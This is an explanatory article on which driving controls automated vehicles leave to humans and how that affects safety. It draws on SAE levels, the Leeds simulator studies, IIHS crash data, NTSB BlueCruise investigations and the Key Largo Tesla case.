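# Which controls must stay with a human in automated vehicles, and what that does to safety

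## Who steers, accelerates and brakes: the basic terms

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Most such cars on sale stay in their lane and keep their distance from the vehicle in front, while the driver watches the road and is ready to take over. A much smaller number, mostly robotaxis in parts of some cities, drive with nobody at the wheel.

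Manufacturers and regulators have divided driving between people and software in many ways. Some leave the driver a pedal, or require a person's permission before the car moves off. Others limit how hard the software may steer or brake, or remove the pedals altogether. Each choice determines who can act, and how quickly, when something goes wrong. People disagree about which choices make driving safer.

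### Dividing the driving task

Lateral control means controlling a vehicle's direction by steering, and longitudinal control means controlling its speed by accelerating and braking. A person or system must also watch the road and respond to it. This means noticing a shape at the kerb, recognising it as a cyclist, judging whether the cyclist requires a response and acting in time. These distinctions come from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, better known as J3016.

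The standard also includes planning manoeuvres, such as when to overtake, and signalling to others. Together, these tasks make up the "dynamic driving task", which excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. So a robotaxi passenger who presses a start button at the kerb is making a decision about the trip, whereas a driver who must tap a pedal before the car pulls away from a red light is doing a small part of the driving. SAE International also lists "control", used on its own, as a deprecated term. This seems reasonable, since a person can have full control of the steering but no control of the speed.

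J3016 sorts automated features into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | Steering | Speed | Watching and responding | If the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1 | System or person | Whichever of the two does not steer | Person | Person takes over at once |
| 2 | System | System | Person | Person takes over at once |
| 3 | System, in set conditions | System, in set conditions | System | Person takes over after a request |
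| 4 | System, in set conditions | System, in set conditions | System | System stops the car safely |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System stops the car safely |

A feature at Level 1 or 2 is a driver assistance system. It can detect some things, as adaptive cruise control must detect the car ahead to follow it, but the driver must still watch the road as a whole. The big change comes at Level 3. From there upwards, the feature is an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task without supervision while it is on. According to SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public, anyone using a Level 1 or 2 feature is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the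 motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later.

The levels describe the role designers intend a person to have, which may differ from what the person does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". This definition is sensible, but it does not help as a safety measure.

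People also don't reliably understand the levels as the engineers meant them. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers work with J3016. They found a gap between the clarity it provides and what those groups understand, but concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise. The wording has since become plainer. The September 2026 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 2 as driver support for "steering AND speed" that requires continual supervision. It also includes a notice that it is not a safety standard. A higher level means that the machine does more of the driving, but not necessarily that it drives better.

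### Five ways to limit the machine

Supervision, the driver's duty at Levels 1 and 2, does not in itself limit what the car may do. The person watches and steps in if needed, but if they do nothing, the car carries on. A good way to compare the five limits with supervision is to ask what happens under each when the person does nothing.

A reserved control is one that only the human may operate. Some parking aids turn the steering wheel while the driver works the pedals, so the car doesn't move unless the driver acts. The driver does part of the driving task rather than monitoring how the machine does it. A reserved control is more worrying when the human uses it only in an emergency. In the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the developer had left emergency braking to the human on board. Strictly speaking, a finished ADS can't have this kind of reserved control,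 because by definition it performs the entire driving task, including braking for pedestrians.

With a confirmation requirement, the system may propose a move but must wait for the driver to confirm it. For example, the car may find a gap in the next lane but change lanes only once the driver presses the indicator stalk. If the driver does nothing, the car stays in its lane, whereas a system under supervision goes ahead unless the driver intervenes. Evasive steering assist is somewhat similar. In the version that *Path Planning and Motion Control in Evasive Steering Assist* (2022) describes, the driver starts the swerve and the system improves on it.

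An action limit caps what the system may command, and it works without anyone having to pay attention. The software might cut off any braking command above a set rate, whatever the driver does. J3016 allows for something similar in a Level 4 or 5 vehicle that has had a failure, which may continue in a "limp-home mode" with restricted speed and steering. However, a cap may prevent the system from doing what a situation requires. A person then has to do it, if one is present and has time.

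An override is a human input that takes precedence over the system's command, such as touching the brake to disengage cruise control. Supervision depends on the driver being able to override the system. But an override also works when the driver is not supervising, and the car cannot reliably tell whether a pedal was pressed by mistake. In the fatal 2019 crash at Key Largo, Florida, the driver's foot on the accelerator overrode the car's speed control. SAE International accepts that manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 vehicles may prevent the user from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

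The last kind is a limit on where or how fast the vehicle may drive itself. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. Until January 2026 Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 system that worked only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The maker or the regulator sets such a limit before the trip, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything during the trip. But the system must recognise when it has reached the edge of its domain, and somebody must be fit to drive from there.

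Real vehicles combine several of these. A supervised car may have an override on every control, a confirmation requirement for lane changes and a cap on its speed.

### What a second of delay costs

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the time that passes between the hazard's appearance and the start of braking, and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act and the second the distance covered while they act.

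A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, has a braking distance of 13.8 m under firm braking of 7 m/s². A driver who reacts in one second travels 13.9 m before braking and stops in a total of about 28 m. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds travels 34.7 m before braking and stops in just over 48 m. If a pedestrian is 30 m ahead, the quicker driver stops about two metres short. The slower driver reaches the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h, because the car covers those 30 m before the brakes come on.

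Each limit changes a different quantity in the formula. Reserving the brake for a human makes t a human reaction time. A cap on braking lowers a, and at 3.5 m/s² the braking term doubles to about 28 m. A limit on speed lowers v, which appears in both terms and is squared in the second. At 100 km/h the same two drivers need about 83 m and 125 m to stop.

A machine can in principle achieve a shorter t. If it began to brake 0.3 seconds after the hazard appeared, the car in the example would stop in about 18 m. But this depends on the system recognising hazards correctly. A system that fails to recognise the pedestrian doesn't brake, and one that misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle brakes hard in front of any vehicle behind it. Concern about such errors is the main reason to want a person in the loop.

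Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most common case of a machine braking without the driver. It brakes hard when a collision is imminent, usually after warning the driver. SAE International leaves AEB outside its levels because it acts only for a moment and doesn't drive on a sustained basis, so a car with AEB and no other automation is at Level 0. A Level 2 car may also have AEB, as a separate function from its ordinary speed control. In an ADS, crash avoidance is part of the driving system itself.

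Some evidence suggests that automatic braking prevents more crashes than warnings alone. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, linked collision warnings alone to 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and warnings combined with automatic braking to 50% fewer. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%. These figures compare cars on the road, whose owners may differ in other ways. The drivers were also doing the driving themselves, so the figures don't measure how a driver responds after twenty minutes with nothing to do.

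There is no single reaction time for such an idle person. Under J3016, a Level 3 system, which lets the person stop watching the road, has to be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the person to take over. The standard doesn't give an exact number there, but a car at 100 km/h travels 139 m in five seconds. Drivers at Levels 1 and 2 get no such interval. In one of the standard's examples, a camera fails, the steering feature shows a message and switches off, and the driver must steer immediately. This design is based on the assumption, which needs testing, that a supervising driver is as ready to respond as one who is driving.

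Braking is not always the best way out, which is why it also matters who steers. As *Path Planning and Motion Control in Evasive Steering Assist* points out, at high speed a car typically needs more distance to avoid a frontal collision by braking than by steering. A rough calculation gives the reason. To move two metres sideways at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, so the distance needed grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with its square. Leaving reaction time aside, at 50 km/h the swerve takes about 12 m and the stop about 14 m. At 100 km/h the figures are 25 m and 55 m. (This ignores the need to straighten up afterwards, and it supposes that the space alongside is empty.)

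### Who decides before the car is sold

Europe and many other places use type approval, in which an authority must examine and approve a type of vehicle, or a system within it, before the maker may sell it. In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator acts afterwards through tests, investigations and recalls. A European authority can therefore make approval of a novel design conditional on a confirmation requirement or a cap, whereas an American maker can generally go ahead unless the design conflicts with an existing standard.

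For systems without a supervising driver, the rules under type approval and self-certification have recently become more alike. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) as UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval. Makers will have to show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system can perform the complete driving task and obey traffic rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. A parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries with self-certification can also use, sets much the same requirements. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)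 would require makers to run a safety management system, write a safety case and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale.

### Two opposed expectations

Many decisions to leave a control with a person are based on the belief that someone who keeps a control stays attentive and catches the machine's errors. A driver who works the accelerator has to look at the gap ahead and already has a foot near the brake. On this view, leaving the control with the driver keeps t short, and taking it away leaves the driver only watching, though still legally responsible.

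The opposing view is that dividing control between driver and car slows the response and makes it unclear who is doing what. A driver who sees brake lights ahead must first work out whether the car is already responding, and the natural way to find out is to wait. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 m during each second of waiting. The driver may also rely on the car for something it cannot do, or press a pedal without realising that this overrides the car's own braking.

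Researchers can investigate much of this dispute by automating one control at a time and recording where drivers look and how soon they act. The results may differ between controls. Steering requires constant small corrections, and making them plausibly keeps a driver's eyes on the road. An emergency brake may go unused for years, so reserving it for a person gives them a grave responsibility but almost nothing to do.

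## Experiments on automating the steering, the speed or both

*Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012) reports the closest test of whether it matters which control a driver keeps. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, the researchers automated the speed for some drivers and the steering for others, then automated both for everyone. They recorded where the drivers looked and what else they did during the drive.

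### Keeping the wheel or keeping the pedals

The 49 drivers sat in a Jaguar cab inside a dome that moved to imitate the forces of a real car. All were experienced, most were men, and their average age was about 48. They drove a simulated three-lane motorway about 55 miles (88.5 km) long, with gentle curves, calm traffic and a speed limit of 70 mph (113 km/h). Each drove the route three times, taking roughly 45 minutes each time. On the first drive they steered and controlled the speed themselves. On the second, 25 drivers only steered, while adaptive cruise control set to 70 mph handled the speed. The other 24 only controlled the speed, while a different system steered. On the third drive the car did both for everyone. The researchers told the drivers that the systems were completely reliable, but also told them to take as much care as on a real road.

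Drivers could eat, read a magazine, do a puzzle, put on make-up, listen to the radio or watch a DVD on a screen in the centre console. Cameras tracked their eyes, and a monitor recorded their heart rate as a rough sign of effort. Most activities took up little of the journey, and listening to the radio isn't very distracting, so the DVD gives the clearest comparison. The table shows the average share of each journey that the DVD was playing.

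| Control kept on the second drive | First drive: driver does both | Second drive: driver does one | Third drive: car does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Speed | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Drivers who controlled only the speed did no better than drivers who controlled only the steering, and they probably did worse. Those who still had to steer hardly changed their habits, while the share of the journey that the other group spent watching a DVD rose from 1.6% to 18.0%, a statistically significant increase. The difference between the two groups on the second drive was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). A difference at least that large would occur about nine times in a hundred if the choice of control had no effect.

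The other measures point the same way. Both groups looked less at the road straight ahead as the car took over more of the driving, and the drop appeared to be greater among those who controlled the speed (again p = 0.09 for the difference on the second drive). Average heart rate fell by about five beats a minute in drivers who controlled the steering and seven in those who controlled the speed, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the results is strong, but none favours leaving the driver in control of speed rather than steering.

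Carsten and colleagues explain the pattern by how far ahead each task makes a driver look. To steer, a driver has to judge a bend before reaching it, and a small error in direction soon takes the car out of its lane. They cite earlier research in which drivers on curves typically left themselves at least 2.5 to 2.9 seconds before the car would cross a lane marking. Holding a steady speed on an open road needs only occasional corrections, and with no car close in front, a driver can look away for a while with little effect.

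That explanation depends on the open road, and the experiment made speed control nearly as easy as possible. The drivers stayed in the middle lane, among traffic moving at about 70 mph, and a car appeared in front of them only if they broke the speed limit. In a stop-start queue, a driver using the accelerator has to watch the car ahead to avoid hitting it. So the result is evidence against the general idea that having any control keeps a driver attentive, but it is weaker evidence about drivers who must use the accelerator in dense traffic.

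Everyone also drove the three conditions in the same order, because the researchers wanted to see whether habits carried over. They may have carried over, since on the third drive, when everyone had identical automation, the drivers who had earlier given up the steering watched the DVD for almost twice as long as the others (p = 0.08). But because the order was fixed, boredom or growing used to the simulator could explain some of the rise from drive to drive. The fixed order affects the comparison between the two groups much less, since both followed the same sequence.

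A more serious gap is that nothing went wrong on any of the drives. The experiment measured attention, which is only a proxy for how fast a driver brakes. At the same institute, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2012) confronted drivers with incidents in *Highly automated driving, secondary task performance and driver state*, and reported that the drivers responded well even when the car had been doing both tasks. However, they compared manual driving with automating both steering and speed. Neither experiment shows whether a driver who still steers reacts to an emergency sooner than one who still controls the speed.

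### Why too little to do can be a problem

Mark Young and Neville Stanton had tested nearly the same four conditions fifteen years earlier. In their 1997 experiment, which Carsten and colleagues describe, people drove on a simulated two-lane rural road with no automation, with adaptive cruise control, with automated steering, and with both. Young and Stanton measured mental workload by how well drivers managed a second task while driving, and by a questionnaire after each drive. Automating the speed alone made no difference to workload, automating the steering alone lowered it, and automating both lowered it most. An experiment in 2002 largely repeated these results.

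Young and Stanton proposed, in their malleable attentional resources theory, that the amount of attention a person has available shrinks when a task is easy. In this theory, the capacity doesn't return at once if the task suddenly becomes hard, so the driver copes badly with a demand that a busier driver would have met. This would lengthen the reaction time t in the stopping formula even for a driver who keeps watching the road.

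A simpler explanation is that drivers with nothing to do look at something else. The Leeds drivers did, but they never faced a sudden demand, so their behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right. If drivers are only looking away, a camera-based alert to look back could fix the problem, but a driver whose attention has shrunk needs something to do.

Later work supports the finding about steering better than the finding about speed. In Leeds, heart rate also fell with adaptive cruise control, where Young and Stanton had seen no change in workload. However, the manual drive always came first, so the drivers may just have calmed down. Carsten and colleagues also point out that Young and Stanton's simulator didn't move. People find it harder to hold a lane when they can't feel the car drift, so the older experiments may have exaggerated how much automated steering relieves drivers.

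Later evidence from real cars is consistent with this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviews some of it in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with newer systems, which steered for longer without a break, than with older systems from the same manufacturer.

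### Sharing the wheel or trading it

In these experiments the steering belonged entirely to the driver or entirely to the software. Engineers can also divide a single control. Under traded control, either the human or the machine steers at any one moment. Under shared control, both act on the wheel at the same time. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give a simple formula for the combined command:

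u = λ·h + (1 − λ)·c

Here h is the driver's input, c the computer's, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the driver's share. At λ = 1 the driver steers alone, and at λ = 0 the computer does. Traded control switches between these two values, and shared control uses the range in between. The introduction to the review swaps the two names, so it helps to check which meaning applies when comparing papers. Wang and colleagues also use "sharing" for dividing whole tasks between driver and computer, as when the driver steers and cruise control manages the speed.

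George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded steering in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The principle of meaningful human control requires that an automated system respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that responsibility for what it does be traceable to at least one human. The researchers wanted to find out when drivers feel they have this kind of control, and whether the feeling is reflected in how they steer.

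The 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. On each run, which took less than two minutes, they overtook a series of slower vehicles on a two-way rural road with oncoming traffic. They did one run with manual steering, four with shared control and four with traded control. In shared control, the driver and the motor could both push on the wheel throughout. In traded control, the software stopped steering when the driver pushed above a small threshold (0.2 newton metres), and gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

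During every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had not intervened. The drivers knew the system was unfinished and might do this.

The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood what they wanted. Drivers complained of a wheel that resisted them and a car that was heading somewhere else. They liked gentle forces that agreed with where they meant to go. This suggests a trade-off in shared control, which keeps the driver's hands busy but leaves the software pushing when the driver most needs to overrule it. George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary because they tested only a few, similar drivers and deliberately kept both modes basic.

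The experiment tested only steering, because the software held the car at 50 km/h and the drivers could not use the accelerator or brake. On a real road, many drivers would slow down for a motorcyclist in their path. So the results can't show whether a shared steering wheel keeps the driver in control better or worse than a brake pedal does.

Other studies suggest that sharing the steering does help keep drivers involved. NTSB cites 2024 work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that yield to a light touch on the wheel. These systems keep the car less precisely centered in its lane, but their drivers stay more engaged, apparently because they can feel that the car's steering is imperfect. This only works if the driver is holding the wheel.

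### Crash rates on the road

Simulators let researchers change one control at a time, but nobody in them can get hurt, and the researchers had told the Leeds drivers that nothing would fail. Driving on public roads involves real danger, but people choose their own cars, and crash records seldom show whether the software was steering at the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have compared cars with and without partial automation (Level 2). The cars without it need to have AEB, because nearly all cars with partial automation have AEB too, and the effect of AEB could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of partial automation.

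*Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that HLDI's larger studies of 2021 did not confirm the signs in an early HLDI bulletin that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, was preventing crashes. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with warning and AEB had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding automated steering to these systems brought no further reduction.

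Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better version of AEB, which used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at much higher speeds. The better AEB could account for the whole difference in the BMW figures, so the figures may not support automating the speed and leaving the steering to the driver.

Insurance claims also include many bumps in car parks, where nobody uses partial automation. Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, therefore used police reports from 17 US states for 2013 to 2022. She counted only crashes on motorways and similar roads in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, since the systems might prevent these. As a check, she repeated the analysis on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers seldom switch the systems on. If the systems were preventing the crashes, the benefit seen on faster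 roads should largely disappear there.

The table gives the crash rate of cars with partial automation divided by the rate of the same models with only the matching crash avoidance features. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile.

| Car and type of crash | Road | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | Fast | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | Slow | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.80 |
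| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | Fast | 0.75 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | Slow | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| BMW, lane departure | Fast | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.17 |

The Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes on fast roads, but the difference was at least as large on slow ones, so something else about the cars or their owners must explain much of the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the gap in lane departure crashes on fast roads was widest in the dark, and IIHS (2024) notes that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better lights.

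Rogues with adaptive cruise control, whose drivers still steered, had a rear-end crash rate on fast roads 0.90 times that of Rogues with AEB alone (interval 0.69 to 1.18), so automating only the speed had no clear effect either. No group of cars had automated steering and manual speed, so the Leeds experiment's main comparison cannot be made with these data.

Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the systems do nothing. The interval for the BMWs is compatible with a 32% reduction in crashes or a 17% increase. The cars were early models, and nobody knew how often their drivers used the systems. In a study of General Motors' Super Cruise, drivers never used the feature in 28% of the cars that had it. The potential benefit is also small, because only about 6% of police-reported crashes in the United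 States in 2021 were of the relevant types and on interstate highways. A system in use for half the miles driven there could prevent at most 3% of all police-reported crashes.

Automating the steering, the speed or both may have opposite effects on safety. Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions, and adaptive cruise control tends to keep a longer gap to the car in front. But several of the road studies that Cicchino cites found that drivers looked away more often and for longer with partial automation than without it. These effects could cancel out, though the crash data are too coarse to show it.

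The evidence for brief emergency interventions is much stronger. AEB with collision warning was associated with 49% fewer rear-end crashes in the Rogues on fast roads. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) compares six bundles of features. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, the most noticeable additional reductions in claims came with AEB that detects pedestrians and with automatic braking in reverse. A bundle that added an alert for inattentive drivers brought no extra benefit, possibly because the alert comes on too rarely. The gains researchers can measure so far come mostly from cars that brake briefly while a person drives.

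### The two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's investigations of two crashes in early 2024 show, at least in part, what the drivers were looking at, which crash rates can't. Both crashes involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways at up to 80 mph (129 km/h). The drivers kept only the ability to override the system and the duty to watch the road.

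On the evening of 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet (396 m), or 12 seconds. Braking firmly, at 7 m/s², the Ford would have needed about 80 m to stop, plus 33 m for each second the driver took to react. The driver of a car ahead had seen the Honda in time and changed lanes.

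The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and at the road for no more than about a second in total. His final look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. NTSB compares these figures with a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, in which drivers met a sudden hazard just after looking back at the road. After looking away for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds to respond and never crashed. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. At the Ford's speed, a car travels about 17 m in that extra half second.

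A camera was monitoring the driver's gaze and had triggered warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. But the system warned only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the windscreen restarted the count. It classed the driver as attentive during the last five seconds. By contrast, the European safety rating programme Euro NCAP looks for monitors that add up short glances away from the road and reset only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds.

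The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Ford Mach-E travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota that had broken down. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The NTSB estimates that the Mach-E's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. She was also probably using a phone, held where the monitoring system would mistake looking at the screen for looking at the road.

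Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact in either case. The car's failure was partly due to its design. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, but the owner's manual did not mention it. AEB was on in both cars, but it brakes only when the camera and radar together detect an obstacle with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to reach that confidence at night and at these speeds. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before the car hit it. At high speed, the design therefore relied on the driver to avoid stopped vehicles, while making it easy for the driver to stop watching for them.

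NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond, and their overreliance on the automation, as the probable cause of each crash. It also faulted Ford's design for letting drivers switch off AEB while using BlueCruise and set the system's speed up to 20 mph above the limit. It asked Ford to keep AEB on, tighten the speed setting and count repeated short glances. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that favour designs that keep drivers engaged over reliance on warnings. Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", the journalist David Shepardson reported, and the federal vehicle safety regulator still had three investigations of BlueCruise open.

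Two crashes cannot show how often BlueCruise prevents or causes crashes, and the records that might give a rate are incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Unlike the other evidence, the San Antonio investigation produced a record of both a crash and where the driver was looking. The Leeds drivers looked away without crashing, and the police reports count crashes without showing where drivers were looking.

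Having to steer would plausibly have helped the driver in San Antonio. A single proper look at the road during the 12 seconds available might have been enough, and the Leeds results suggest that people look at the road more when they have to steer. Having to hold the accelerator on a nearly empty motorway would probably have helped less. The driver in Philadelphia was so drunk that giving her more of the driving might only have changed the kind of crash. A cap on speed seems more likely to have helped there. The stationary cars could have been visible from about 160 m, if no other vehicle was in the way. With braking of 7 m/s², a driver would have 2.8 seconds to react at 71 mph and 6.5 seconds at the posted 45 mph. The NTSB found that the car's own warning and braking would also have been more likely to help at the lower speed.

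## The 2019 Key Largo crash: the driver's foot on the accelerator

In the Leeds experiment, the drivers who controlled only the speed never faced an emergency. The driving was divided in almost the same way in a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was pressing the accelerator of a Tesla Model S while Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, steered. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

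Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. Their case, Benavides v. Tesla, put an unusually detailed account of the drive on the public record. Much of it is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Judge Beth Bloom wrote the order before the trial, separating the facts both sides accepted from those a jury would have to decide.

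### The last minute of the drive

McGee, who drove the 100 miles from Boca Raton two or three times a week, was approaching a T-junction on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane country road. He had Autopilot on. Its Autosteer function kept the car in its lane, and its Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and kept a gap to any vehicle ahead. On a road like this, the cruise control would not go faster than 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph (100 km/h).

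| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 66 seconds | A message on the display warns that the cruise control will not brake |
| About 11 seconds | The car is 1,000 feet (305 m) away, with a clear view of the junction |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborts and shows a visual alert |
| 0 | The car hits the Tahoe |

The times of the message and the abort come from the car's data. The 11 seconds is how long a car takes to cover 305 m at 62 mph.

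The order gives no exact time for when McGee dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. While he was reaching, the car detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning and did not brake. McGee told the police that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up, but according to the order he did not brake before the impact.

An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to stop. At 62 mph, with firm braking of 7 m/s², a car stops within 55 m once the brakes are on. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would have needed about 124 m to stop, less than half the distance available. McGee accepted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The final alert came too late for braking to prevent it. The car was then about 46 m from the Tahoe and would still have hit it at about 25 mph even if he had braked instantly.

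### What the pressed pedal changed

Pressing the accelerator suspended the cruise control, so it would not hold the car at 45 mph or brake while McGee's foot stayed down. If he had lifted his foot, the cruise control would have resumed automatically at the set speed.

Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the accelerator 20% of the way down, and that McGee never pressed it further than that. So Autosteer kept steering the car along the road until Autopilot aborted just before the impact.

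It is harder to establish whether the pressed pedal disabled AEB, and the two sides disagreed about it. AEB and the separate collision warning could both work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), but neither came on. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, gave other likely reasons why AEB did not, including the angle of the parked Tahoe, the lighting and the car's speed. He never said definitively that it should have come on. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) said AEB brakes only for objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was off the road. If Tesla's description is right, AEB might not have braked even with McGee's foot off the accelerator.

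Without McGee's foot on the accelerator, the car could well have run through the junction anyway, at 45 mph instead of 62. The cruise control was designed to follow vehicles in the same lane, and McGee understood that the car would not stop for signs. At 45 mph, the car would have carried about half as much energy, and a driver who looked up late would have needed 29 m of braking rather than 55 m. The clearest harm from the override was therefore the extra speed. It is much less certain that the override also prevented braking that would have avoided the crash.

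### Why a driver might expect the car to brake

McGee testified that he thought Autopilot would stop the car before it hit a parked one. He also accepted that looking out for stop signs was his job. A driver can know that he is responsible and still count on the car to catch his mistakes.

The design made it easy to believe the car would still brake. Pressing the accelerator suspended the cruise control's braking but left the steering on, and steering is the more noticeable kind of help. The only notice about braking was a visual message that appeared after six seconds of override, more than a minute before the crash. Even a driver who read it might have expected automatic emergency braking to work, because the message concerned cruise control, which is a separate function. Everyday use could also mislead drivers, because cruise control resumes at once when they press the pedal for a few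 seconds and let go. Pressing it may come to feel like a small adjustment to a system that is still controlling the car.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged high expectations. In September 2016 he said the radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on than off. There is no evidence that McGee heard any such statement. McGee said his beliefs came from information about the car, and that he had probably watched videos online, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

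McGee's use of Autopilot also counts against the idea that leaving a driver in charge of a control keeps them attentive. At the time of the crash he had his foot on the accelerator and, by Tesla's account, one hand on the wheel, but he wasn't looking at the road. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings. A lockout was meant to last for the rest of the drive, but McGee often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. He had already been locked out once on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have locked him out again.

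### The dispute over who caused the crash

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding in the dark, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, and Tesla said that "no other car in existence would have stopped" in those circumstances. It cited tests of the most advanced cars of 2019, none of which could have avoided a crash at his speed. Moore conceded that McGee might have been distracted and crashed even without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without it.

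The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported Tesla, argued in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that ordinary buyers would not expect a car to take back control from someone who was steering and accelerating. It also warned that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane would brake more often for hazards that weren't there, and that the car behind might then hit it.

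These are good answers to the claim that the car should have braked. They are less convincing against the plaintiffs' two other design claims, about where Autopilot could operate and how it kept drivers attentive.

The owner's manual warned drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Moore pointed out that the car could identify the class of road it was on, which it would also need to do to apply a 45 mph limit on ordinary roads. Tesla could have used that information to make Autosteer unavailable there, and by 2019 at least two other manufacturers had restricted their systems to suitable roads. Without Autosteer, McGee would have had to steer. The Leeds results suggest that he would then have looked at the road more, though they can't show what he in particular would have done.

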